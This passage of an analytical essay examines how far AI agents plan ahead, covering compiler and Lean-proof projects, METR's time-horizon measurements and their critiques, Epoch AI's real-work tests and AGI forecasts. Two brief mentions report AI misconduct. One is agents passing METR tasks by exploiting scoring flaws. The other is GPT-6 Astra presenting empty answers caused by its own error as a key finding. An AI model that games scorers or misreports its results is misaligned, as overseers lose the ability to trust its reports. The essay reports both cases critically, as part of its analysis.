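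*ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests much newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The models have to write code for three-dimensional scenes in which one event mechanically triggers the next, like a row of falling dominoes. On one group of tasks, Astra's score with 13 stages was about a fifth of its score on short sequences. Fable did about as badly when it ran in Claude Code, a program that lets it act as an agent. Without Claude Code, its score dropped sharply at around five stages.

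Astra held up best when it worked through a similar program, Codex CLI. One likely reason is that an agent can run its code, find the stage that fails and fix it, whereas a model that only writes has to get every stage right without testing any of them.

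## Machines that build tools and carry out long projects

In 2026, agents that could test their work as they went finished some very long projects, including a program that can build the Linux operating system and a proof made up of 29,511 theorems. Such figures measure plan length, which is different from planning depth.

The fair test of animal toolmaking proposed earlier requires new materials, no demonstration and nothing in view to prompt each step. Few machine projects meet those conditions, so it helps to ask four questions about each. Had the model learned in training from the solution or something close to it? Who chose the subgoals, given that choosing them can be the hardest part of a search? How quickly did errors become apparent? And could the work be split so that each agent had to plan only a few steps ahead?

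### Physical tools

In the Virtual Tools game, a player sees a simple two-dimensional scene, such as a ball on a shelf and a container below. The player places one of three objects somewhere in the scene and lets it fall. The object might land on a lever, which throws the ball into the container. *Rapid trial-and-error learning with simulation supports flexible tool use and physical reasoning* (2019), by Kelsey Allen, Kevin Smith and Joshua Tenenbaum, uses a computer model to explain how people solve these problems. The model has three parts: some knowledge of how objects behave, a way to simulate an action before trying it, and a way to learn from both simulated and real attempts.

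The causal chain in such a scene may have four or five events, but the planning depth is one, because the player acts only once. The tools are also ready-made. In 2025 researchers at the University of Pennsylvania used a vision-language model, which takes in pictures as well as text, to design both a tool for a robot and the movements for using it. A physics simulator tested the designs, and the model then varied and combined the best ones. This is real toolmaking, but the sequence is only one tool and one use, and every attempt gets a score. A search like this can find a good tool even if the model can't foresee which design will work.

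Machines have also produced some designs that work outside a simulator. Anthropic reports in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that its newest model designed three working electronic devices from scratch during testing. Designing a circuit is harder than designing a scoop for a robot because a circuit has many parts that must work together. How much foresight the task takes depends on how often someone can build a version, switch it on and report what went wrong.

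### Games with long recipes

In the video game Minecraft, the rules fix the number of intermediate products, which makes chains easy to count. A player starting with nothing needs 11 other items before the first diamond:

log → planks → sticks → crafting table → wooden pickaxe → cobblestone → stone pickaxe → iron ore → furnace → iron ingot → iron pickaxe → diamond

The order can vary a little, but the player needs each pickaxe to get the material for the next. If we count roughly as Haidle did for the Schöningen spear, the longest chain of things that act on one another has five members (the player, three pickaxes and the diamond), as hers did.

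In 2025 Danijar Hafner and colleagues reported in Nature that their program Dreamer had learned to get diamonds in Minecraft without watching a person play. Its designers did help it with subgoals, by giving it a point the first time in each game that it obtained each of the 12 items in the sequence that ends with a diamond. It also needed tens of millions of practice actions.

During training, Dreamer still imagined only about 15 actions ahead. It relied on learned values for everything after that, which made its method a mixture of planning and habit. Minecraft runs at 20 steps per second, so 15 actions take less than a second, while getting to a diamond takes thousands of actions.

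A language model, by contrast, was trained on text that includes players' guides, so it can list the whole chain of steps before it starts, and the game mostly tests whether it can carry them out. Voyager, a 2023 agent based on GPT-4, wrote small programs for jobs such as making a pickaxe, tried them in the game and stored the ones that worked. It could then use each stored program as a single step, so it made its own software tools, although its designers had supplied the basic commands. It reached diamond tools in one of three runs.

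Factorio, a game about building factories, is harder in a different way because all the stages of production have to run at once. To make one kind of "science pack", a factory has to smelt copper ore into plates, draw the plates into cable, build the cable into circuits, put the circuits into mechanical arms and combine the arms with conveyor belts. That is only five stages, but a badly placed belt at one stage can cut off supplies to the next. When Jack Hopkins and colleagues tested language models on the game in early 2025, the models, which are now long out of date, set up electric drills but failed to automate the production of circuits.

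### A compiler in two weeks

A compiler translates the code people write into instructions a processor can carry out. Programmers use compilers to make other programs, so a compiler is a little like a tool for making tools. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler for the programming language C in early 2026. The work took two weeks and cost just under $20,000. The compiler has 100,000 lines of code, passes 99% of the tests in most standard collections and can build a working version of Linux for three types of processor.

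The agents had no central plan. Each one claimed a task, usually the next most obvious problem, by writing a small text file. It then did the task, merged its changes with the other agents' changes and started a new session with no memory of the last. There were nearly 2,000 sessions, so if all 16 agents worked around the clock, a session lasted less than three hours on average. Only the code and notes about progress and failed approaches carried over between sessions. This way of working looks much more like online planning than preplanning.

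The "Almost" in the title of InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) is accurate, because Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and other parts of the environment that showed the agents whether they were making progress. When new features kept breaking old ones, for example, he added a system that checked every change before the agents could merge it. He thinks the tests have to be nearly perfect, because otherwise the agents will solve the wrong problem.

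The agents depended heavily on being able to split the work. While there were hundreds of separate failing tests, each agent could take a different one. But building the kernel, the core of Linux, is one giant task. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes, so they achieved no more than one agent would have.

Carlini got them moving again with GCC, an established compiler. His new test compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and only a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the kernel then worked, the selected files were fine. If it didn't, the agents could switch some of those files to GCC and try again. With one bad file among 1,024, halving the suspects each time would find it in ten tests. The comparison turned one huge failure into many small ones, and different agents could fix different files. (Some bugs appeared only when two particular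 files came together, so the agents also had to search for pairs.)

The finished compiler still has serious weaknesses. The programs it produces run less efficiently than those GCC produces with all optimizations turned off. To start up on some PCs, Linux needs a piece of code that fits into 32 kilobytes, but the agents' compiler produced a version of more than 60, so GCC compiles this part instead. Carlini tried hard to fix several such problems but didn't fully succeed, because repairs frequently broke something else. This could be due to poor overall planning or to the model not understanding a large program well enough.

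The agents had no internet access, but their model's training data certainly included a great deal about C compilers. Chris Lattner, who has created several widely used compilers, reviewed the code and described it as more like a competent textbook implementation than an experimental one (quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog). That fits a model putting together a well-known design. The compiler is still a large advance, since earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working one.

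### Rebuilding a program from its behaviour

In MirrorCode, a benchmark by METR and the research group Epoch AI, an AI model has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. The copy's output must match the original's exactly, including in hidden tests. The 25 programs range from small utilities to tools for cryptography and biology.

One of them, gotree, is a biology toolkit with more than 40 commands and about 16,000 lines of code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. According to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, the same model had the highest overall score, 56%, when the benchmark came out. Every model failed the most complex tasks. A single attempt at one task ran for 19 days and cost $2,600. Progress has been fast, though. Clark (2026), in the newsletter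 Import AI, quotes a summary estimating that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar.

The original programs are public, so a model may have seen their code in training. Epoch AI tested what the models had memorized. Models rebuilt several programs without showing any sign of having memorized them, and failed on some despite signs that they had. This suggests that copying from memory doesn't explain most of the results, though Epoch AI can't rule out that it helped.

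Even a model that has never seen the code gets a lot of help from the task. The original program defines what every command should do, so the model doesn't have to decide what would be useful, and the list of commands is nearly a ready-made list of subgoals. An engineer inventing gotree would have had to work out both the commands and the subgoals.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

The longest chains so far are mathematical proofs written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Mathematicians writing for each other skip steps that seem obvious, but a Lean proof must include them. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first proof, which is 129 pages long, in 1995. In August 2026 dozens of Claude agents wrote a version of 13 million lines that Lean could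 check, and Anthropic published it in September.

People had done much of the large-scale planning decades before. The agents followed a simplified account of Wiles's argument by three other mathematicians and adapted 106 files from earlier projects in Lean. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a five-year grant for the same job, thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from the result but a great deal about what computers can now formalize.

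The agents had to fill in everything between the known main steps of the proof, including deciding which smaller statements to prove. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote none of the mathematics and only one line of Lean, the statement of the theorem. They occasionally commented on priorities, for instance by asking for a particular theorem soon.

Their first attempts failed because the agents, after some early success, lost track of the state, as models do in the Tower of Hanoi, and stopped working together effectively. The solution was Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026), a laboratory at Columbia University, describes as a unified tree of mathematical statements. When an agent split a statement into smaller ones, the platform recorded the links and showed other agents which pieces were ready to work on, so no agent had to keep track of all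 29,511 theorems.

The platform also let agents work on a chain of theorems out of order. If theorem C follows from theorem B, an agent can prove that B implies C before anyone has proved B. A crow has to get a stone before it can drop it into a box, but an agent can prove the last step of a chain first. On the evening of the 11th day, an agent proved the last open statement, and within seconds the platform marked the theorems that depended on it as proved, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

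Working out of order can waste effort, because a correct step from B to C is useless if B turns out to be false. Lean rejects a faulty proof immediately, but it doesn't detect when an agent has chosen a false subgoal, so the agents usually checked each other's statements before trying to prove them. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma, but another caught the mistake before any agent had started a proof that relied on the lemma. It did so by calculating a case that the first agent had only reasoned about.

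The agents were poor at predicting how long their work would take. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of an important theorem, and they finished it that evening. Later, one agent took two hours and 16 minutes over a step that another had expected to take weeks. They also underestimated some of the work. One agent estimated that a lemma would take days, and another then noticed that it depended on a result the project had expected to take months. The agents evidently hadn't worked out the route in detail in advance. They could finish anyway because a wrong estimate did little damage and they could change the plan as they went.

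In November Anthropic repeated the project with 1,000 agents and a newer model (Martin, 2026, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*). This time the agents had only general tools and a shared database, without Prove2Me or a researcher directing them. They finished in 28.7 hours, about nine times as fast, and their proof was one-seventh as long.

The second run needed less supervision but was given more of the plan at the start. Its agents received 60 statements to prove (the theorem and 59 milestones), a one-sentence sketch of the proof, and 47 lemmas that the first team had already proved. One agent led and the other 999 helped. The two runs differed in model, number of agents, tools and subgoals, so comparing them can't show how much of the speed came from better planning.

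### The enormous theorem

The classification of finite simple groups is a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by around 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of AI agents translated it into Lean in 24 days, producing about 43.1 million lines of code.

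Axiom, an AI company, was more involved than Anthropic's researchers had been. Its engineers and mathematicians directed the agents, which started with a blueprint of 108 milestones. The blueprint is on the project's website, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues. According to Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a Chinese news article, the team divided the work further into about 380 small tasks.

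This time the published proofs contained errors. Most were minor, such as misprints in tables, but 34 departures from the published record were more noteworthy. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which the classification depends on. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true but its published proof was wrong. Huxiu dates the faulty argument to 1986 and reports that Axiom repaired it with the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, building on Solomon's 1976 work. The repair required a new theorem.

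The faulty argument had therefore stood for 40 years before Lean exposed it during a 24-day project. Wiles also announced a flawed proof, in June 1993. A reviewer's question revealed the gap about two months later, and he needed a year to close it. Without automatic checks, a mathematician can build on an error in a long proof for a very long time.

But Lean checks only the logic of a proof, not whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, recommends testing AI-written Lean code before relying on it. For Fermat's Last Theorem, a separate program confirmed that the agents had proved the same statement as the one in Lean's standard library.

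### How much of the plan was already there

| Project | Solution in the training data? | Who chose the subgoals? | How quickly did errors show? | Could the work be split? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer's diamond | No | The designers, with a reward for each item | At the next item | No, each item depends on earlier ones |
| C compiler | Much about similar compilers | Mostly the tests, with agents picking among them | At the next test | Yes, but for the kernel only with GCC's help |
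| Copy of gotree | Possibly | Mostly the original program | When the output differed | Partly, by command |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | The published proof, but not the full Lean version | The published proof for large steps, agents for small ones | At once for proofs, later for false subgoals | Yes |
| Finite simple groups | The published proof, with errors | The published proof and Axiom's blueprint | At once for proofs | Yes |

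In every row, people supplied a good part of the plan, sometimes long before the project began. So these projects show that agents can fill in thousands of missing steps between landmarks, but not that an agent can work out a path of thousands of steps by itself. Many people would still have considered filling in those steps to be planning if a human team had done it.

This kind of help doesn't guarantee success. Every MirrorCode task comes with an original program to imitate, and the models still failed the most complex tasks. A known route isn't always necessary, either. Anthropic contrasts its Fermat project with AI-driven work on the Riemann hypothesis, which produced new mathematics.

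Agents working on new mathematics can still check their steps. Anthropic reports that Claude often writes partial Lean proofs while it looks for a new result, and seems to use them, like numerical simulations, to test its ideas. The agent makes these tools itself, and they help it find errors sooner. A project in which a bad decision takes months to show, such as opening a factory in the wrong place, would test foresight more than an even longer proof would.

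## How long a task AI agents can finish

The projects in the last section are hard to rank by length, since 100,000 lines of compiler code and 13 million lines of Lean measure different things. METR puts tasks on a common scale by measuring how long people take to do them. The 50% time horizon of the leading AI models, meaning the length of task they complete half the time, has grown from a few minutes to about a work week in under four years.

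### From human working time to one number

METR draws its tasks mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The suite it introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. Each task comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result.

METR first pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long (the square root of 1 × 4). This gives one very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. About 29% of the tasks have no usable times, often because too few people succeeded, so METR uses an expert's estimate for them.

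The people and the AI agents know only what is in the instructions about the project. METR compares a two-hour task to what a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the program might need much less time.

Each agent then attempts every task about six to eight times, and each attempt either passes or fails. Reviewers check suspicious runs in case the agent passed by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

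Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 100% on very short tasks to near zero on very long ones. The predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)ᵝ)

The fit estimates two numbers for each model, *h* and β. The formula gives a 50% chance of success when *t* = *h*, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For a model with a horizon of two hours and a β of 1, the curve predicts 80% success on half-hour tasks, 50% on two-hour tasks and 20% on eight-hour tasks. This model's 80% time horizon is therefore half an hour.

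METR stresses that the time horizon measures difficulty, and that 1,000 separate one-hour problems don't count as one long task. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions.

### From minutes to a work week

Thomas Kwa and colleagues introduced the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* revised the suite and doubled the number of tasks that take at least eight hours, from 14 to 31. The table gives METR's estimates under the revised suite:

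| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

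The last row comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later, she considered her forecasts for software much too conservative. She also warned against taking the 12 hours literally, because the model could already do nearly everything in the suite.

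An estimate of a 50% horizon depends mostly on tasks that a model sometimes passes and sometimes fails. For the newest models, these were the longest tasks. There were only 31 of them, and METR had timed people on just five. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026), adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that should take people far longer than those in the old suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. According to the same report, the horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

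A horizon that doubles every seven months grows a little over threefold in a year, while one that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold. The estimated doubling time depends on the starting year and the tasks. In January, using its new task suite, METR estimated 131 days for the trend since 2023 and 89 days for the trend since 2024. The old suite had given 165 days since 2023. The new suite made the trend steeper because it lowered the horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%.

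The November figure of 3.6 months is about 110 days, within the confidence interval of 107 to 161 days that METR gave in January for growth since 2023. So the new figure doesn't show that progress has sped up since then, but it suggests that progress hasn't slowed down. The work week also fits the earlier measurements, since a horizon of 12 hours in February, doubling every 3.6 months, would have reached about 46 hours by September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

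### Testing a constant failure rate

Agents fail more often on longer tasks, but the growth of the horizon over the years doesn't show why. Toby Ord proposed in 2025 that they fail at a constant rate per unit of task length. If so, a model's 50% horizon determines its horizon at every other success rate.

GPT-5 makes a good test. METR first gave it a 50% horizon of 137 minutes (the 3.6 hours in the table came later, with the revised suite). At a constant failure rate, its 80% horizon should be

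137 × ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) = 44 minutes

The forum user tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* that METR put GPT-5's 80% horizon, the length of task it can finish 80% of the time, at only 25 minutes. Such a short 80% horizon is not unusual. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were about five times shorter than 50% horizons, while a constant failure rate would make them only about three times shorter.

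One possible explanation is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty. Suppose that GPT-5 does fail at a constant rate within every task, but that there are two kinds of task. On half of them it has an even chance of getting through 22 hours' worth of work. On the other half it has an even chance of getting through only 35 minutes' worth. The last column of this table shows the combined success rate:

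| Human working time | METR's curve for GPT-5 | Same constant failure rate on all tasks | Two kinds of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 89% | 95% | 91% |
| 25 minutes | 80% | 88% | 80% |
| 137 minutes | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% | 9% | 39% |

The mixture of hard and easy tasks reproduces both of METR's horizons because agents fail many short tasks that are hard and finish many long tasks that are easy. With only two kinds of task, it predicts too high a success rate at eight hours, but a wider spread of difficulty could correct that.

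METR's results for individual tasks support this explanation. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. The results varied between attempts only on the rest. If length alone determined the chance of success, nearly all of these tasks would have had mixed results. A 50% horizon of two hours therefore doesn't mean that the model has a 50% chance of finishing each two-hour task.

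METR's method could also explain part of the gap between 44 and 25 minutes. METR reads the 25 minutes off a fitted curve, and it has found that other reasonable curves can double the 80% horizon of recent models. If GPT-5's doubled, it would be 50 minutes, which is longer than the 44 minutes a constant failure rate predicts.

*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compares two curves for how AI models' success rates fall as problems take humans longer, using a well-known collection of mathematical programming problems. One is an exponential curve, which assumes a constant failure rate, and the other is METR's logistic curve. The two curves give similar time horizons and put the models in much the same order. The paper describes the logistic curve as a convenient summary that doesn't explain how a model's reasoning gets worse as problems get harder.

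The choice between a constant failure rate and METR's curve matters more when failure has serious consequences. For GPT-5, a constant failure rate gives a 99% horizon of two minutes, while METR's curve gives about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

### What the fitted curve assumes

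METR's curve treats every doubling of human working time as the same increase in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on METR's data from 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They estimated from the data how difficulty for AI rises with human time, and checked the result on groups of tasks left out of the fit. Their version predicted success better than METR's type of curve on all 12 measures they used, though much of the improvement was for models with horizons between two and 15 minutes.

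Difficulty for AI models rose fairly steadily with task length over most of the range, but it hardly rose between two and 30 minutes. Extending the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

This flat stretch is hard to explain by accumulating errors alone. If each extra step added the same risk, half-hour tasks would be clearly harder than two-minute ones. Something else must offset the extra length, perhaps that the shorter tasks in this range require rarer knowledge. METR built the suite from three separate collections of tasks, so the flat stretch may also be related to where one collection ends and another begins.

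Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. They also estimated each model's ability on a scale with no units, as examiners do when they compare pupils who took different tests. When they rescaled these estimates to fit METR's chart, the estimates matched METR's horizons almost perfectly, and better than Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of the models' ability at this kind of task, even where its hours and minutes are slightly wrong.

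A more basic objection is that the method itself produces the trend. The forum user shash42 argues in *How to game the METR plot* (2025) that once METR assumes a logistic curve, almost any model that solves one more task will continue the straight line on its chart. The logistic curve does tend to turn each additional success into a percentage increase in the horizon, but it doesn't make models solve additional tasks at a steady pace over the years. Nguyen and Fithian point out that release dates play no part in the calculation, so the growth over time is a real finding.

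The exact length of a long horizon is much less certain. In a March 2026 note for METR, Alexander Barry examined how modelling choices affect these estimates. METR had just corrected a mistake that had inflated recent horizons by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes failed very easy tasks, so in one experiment Barry counted all its attempts at tasks shorter than 15 minutes as successes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though its record had improved.

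This happened because a logistic curve gives almost no probability to failures on very short tasks. Fitting a few of them makes the whole curve slope more gently, which lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% horizon. Removing those failures made the curve steeper and nearly doubled the 80% horizon, to more than two hours. Barry tried about ten other types of curve, which lowered the 50% horizon for recent models by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

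The human times are another source of error. Barry estimates that 80% of single attempts by people fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. These errors probably make the longest tasks look longer than they are. In a suite with few really long tasks, one that appears to take 20 hours is more likely to be a shorter task that someone overestimated than a longer one that someone underestimated. Correcting for this might lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, but Barry can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

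A handful of tasks can also change the result. When Barry left out the 34 public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon dropped from 12 hours to about seven. Nearly all of the drop came from removing five research tasks on which the model did particularly well. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks. Barry considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

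A twofold error equals one doubling, or about four months of progress at recent rates. That is too small to explain the roughly 200-fold rise from 3.5 minutes to 12 hours. But it means that METR's chart can't reliably rank two models released a few months apart, and that a horizon of "a work week" could easily be three days or two weeks.

Adding longer tasks makes the sample larger at the top end, but Nguyen and Fithian warned a month before METR's November update that difficulty may not keep rising with length in the same way once tasks take people more than 30 hours. If it rises more slowly there, a small improvement in the models could raise the horizon sharply, and if it rises faster, the horizon could seem to stall while the models are still improving.

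### Work without an answer key

A program can check the result of every task in METR's older suite. METR says this makes the tasks much cleaner than most real work, which often involves other people and has no exact measure of success. In its follow-up research, agents did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of only running automatic tests.

The November update therefore includes tasks that depend on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises a report by MIT Technology Review on two of these tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers to score, and the researchers found none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

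Training may account for part of this weakness. Developers improve models by rewarding correct results, which works well in mathematics and programming because a computer can check an answer at once. It is harder when nobody can define success exactly or success takes months to show, as with choosing a new research direction.

Epoch AI tested models on work that its own staff do regularly. In the first round, in October, it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It judged the results by the standards it applies to its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Only a score of 100% would have meant that Epoch AI could hand over a task completely.

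The models did better at programming and data analysis than at work that required taste or judgment. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style, but its chart was so crowded that it was hard to read. Models could suggest promising research topics, but had trouble turning them into experiments someone could carry out.

Epoch AI repeated the test in November with six newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met the standard for employees, not even the two that scored highest on Epoch AI's general index of AI capabilities.

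These results are compatible with a horizon of a work week. METR's headline figure requires success only half the time, while Epoch AI requires work that it could use without corrections. Epoch AI's tasks also lean towards what models can't yet do. It removed a simple chart-making task, which it now partly automates, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try. The sample is small too, with eleven tasks from one research organisation.

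In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), the writer Ramez Naam found a much larger gap between horizons derived from METR's chart and figures that OpenAI and Google published on AI use inside their companies. At 80% success, the derived horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

Naam used estimates that convert each model's score on Epoch AI's index into METR's units, rather than horizons METR had measured for these models, so errors in the conversion could account for some of the difference. The companies' staff also know their own projects well, while METR times people who are new to a task. Still, a 33-fold difference would be hard to explain by statistical choices that double or halve a horizon. METR says that a model with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do eight hours of an experienced professional's work, and it expects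 horizons for different kinds of valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

Outside software, the time a task takes people may not be the right measure of how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR research in which the time people needed to answer questions about videos poorly predicted whether AI models would answer them correctly. Matthias Mertens and colleagues found the same in 2026 for a broad range of tasks from ordinary jobs.

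### How much foresight a long task takes

An agent in METR's tests can run its code, read the error message and try again. It can therefore finish a long task by online planning, and so could the people whose completion times METR used to measure the task's length. Players of the four-in-a-row game described earlier looked only about five moves ahead after hours of practice, and programmers who finish a week-long task may not look much further at any one moment. A model that matches them on the task needn't look further either.

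METR notes that agents take fewer actions than people. Agents often write a whole piece of code in one go, where a person would write some, test it and write more. An agent that does this settles more of the work before it gets any feedback. That could be a sign of greater planning depth, or the agent may have learned the whole pattern from similar code. The task's length in human hours is the same either way, so it can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

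Without any written reasoning, GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes. For the best models working as agents, it was about 40 hours, or 60 to 160 times as long. The ratio is only approximate because the two estimates come from different tasks, but most of the longer horizon evidently depends on the model being able to write things down, use tools and look at the results.

Researchers could measure this more directly by taking feedback away. They could give an agent the same long tasks twice, once letting it test its code as usual and once letting it run the code only at the end. A third version could make some early decisions irreversible, such as how the program stores its data. An agent that had planned the work in detail should do almost as well under these restrictions. If its horizon fell from 40 hours to one hour, its success on the original tasks must have depended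 mainly on noticing and fixing mistakes.

One failure in Epoch AI's test shows that an agent can fail to make even this kind of repair. GPT-6 Astra had to run a small pilot experiment on other AI models, and it set the limit on the length of their answers too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Avoiding the mistake required looking only one step ahead, and GPT-6 Astra could still have raised the limit when it saw the empty answers. Instead, it reported them as a key finding about the models' abilities.

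## What planning limits imply for AI forecasts

Forecasters used task length to predict AI progress well before METR began to measure it. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, circulated a long draft report on how much computation it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy. The report is known as "biological anchors" because it used the human brain and other biological quantities as reference points. One of its most important numbers was what Cotra called horizon length.

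### Length as a cost and as a yardstick

Cotra's horizon length is the amount of experience it takes, during training, to tell whether a small change to a model has made it better or worse. A model that predicts the next word finds out at once. A model that is learning to run a company might have to run one for a year. In simplified form, her estimate was

training computation = computation per second of experience × horizon length in seconds × number of trials

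If the other two numbers stay the same, training with a horizon of a year takes about a million times as much computation as training with a horizon of 30 seconds. Cotra didn't know how long the horizon needed to be, so she gave some weight to lengths from seconds to years. Her median date for such an AI was around 2050.

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most mental work as well as people. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Ngo (2023) suggested replacing this single threshold with a scale based on human working time. A "t-AGI" beats most human experts at most mental tasks when the experts have time *t* to do them. A one-second AGI would answer trivia questions, a one-hour AGI would diagnose patients, and a one-month AGI would found a startup.

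Ngo expected long tasks to stay difficult for some time. People also struggle to stay coherent over long periods, and a language model's text becomes less like its training data as it gets longer. Training on long tasks also takes more time and computation. His rough guess was that *t* would grow tenfold every 18 months, so that in 2029 or 2030 AI would be able to stay coherent over several days.

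Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI Futures Project, replied that growth would start slowly and then accelerate, and that AI would pursue plans over several days by the end of 2027. He thought developers could train models mostly on short tasks and then add a little training on longer ones. He said this was why he expected the necessary training to take about 10²⁹ operations, while Cotra expected something like 10³⁶.

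So far Kokotajlo's view has held up better, at least for software. The leading models reached a 50% time horizon of about a work week in 2026. But METR's measure is much easier to meet than Ngo's. A model needs to succeed only half the time, the tasks are mostly programming, and the people it is compared with are new to the project.

The idea behind Cotra's horizon length may still be right. A programming task can take a week and give useful feedback every few minutes, so its horizon length in her sense is short. Choosing a research direction may take an afternoon, but nobody knows for months whether the choice was good. The models are weak at work that depends on judgment, as we would expect if slow feedback hinders learning more than task length does.

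Another reader of Ngo's post doubted that tasks should be grouped by length. He had spent a month or two helping to design a new kind of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. By the end he had developed a set of ideas specific to that device, and could list the effects of a design change within seconds. Summarising a 10,000-page book might also take a month, but a machine can summarise the chapters separately. He thought language models would never be able to do the lidar work. AI has since produced new mathematics, so that prediction looks too strong, but his distinction between the two kinds of task is a good one. Ngo agreed that AI wouldn't become able to do all one-month tasks at once, though he expected the gaps between them to be shorter than people would otherwise think.

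### How Cotra's forecast for 2026 fared

On 14 January 2026 Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would be below about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above about 40. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours. Extending the trend since 2019 gave a little under 20 hours, and she raised this somewhat because recent progress might have been faster.

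Cotra's forecast allowed for the horizon to double a little over twice in a year. With Claude Opus 4.6, it more than doubled within weeks. METR's suite had 19 software tasks that should take a person more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Cotra no longer thought it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. In March she guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if METR could still measure it.

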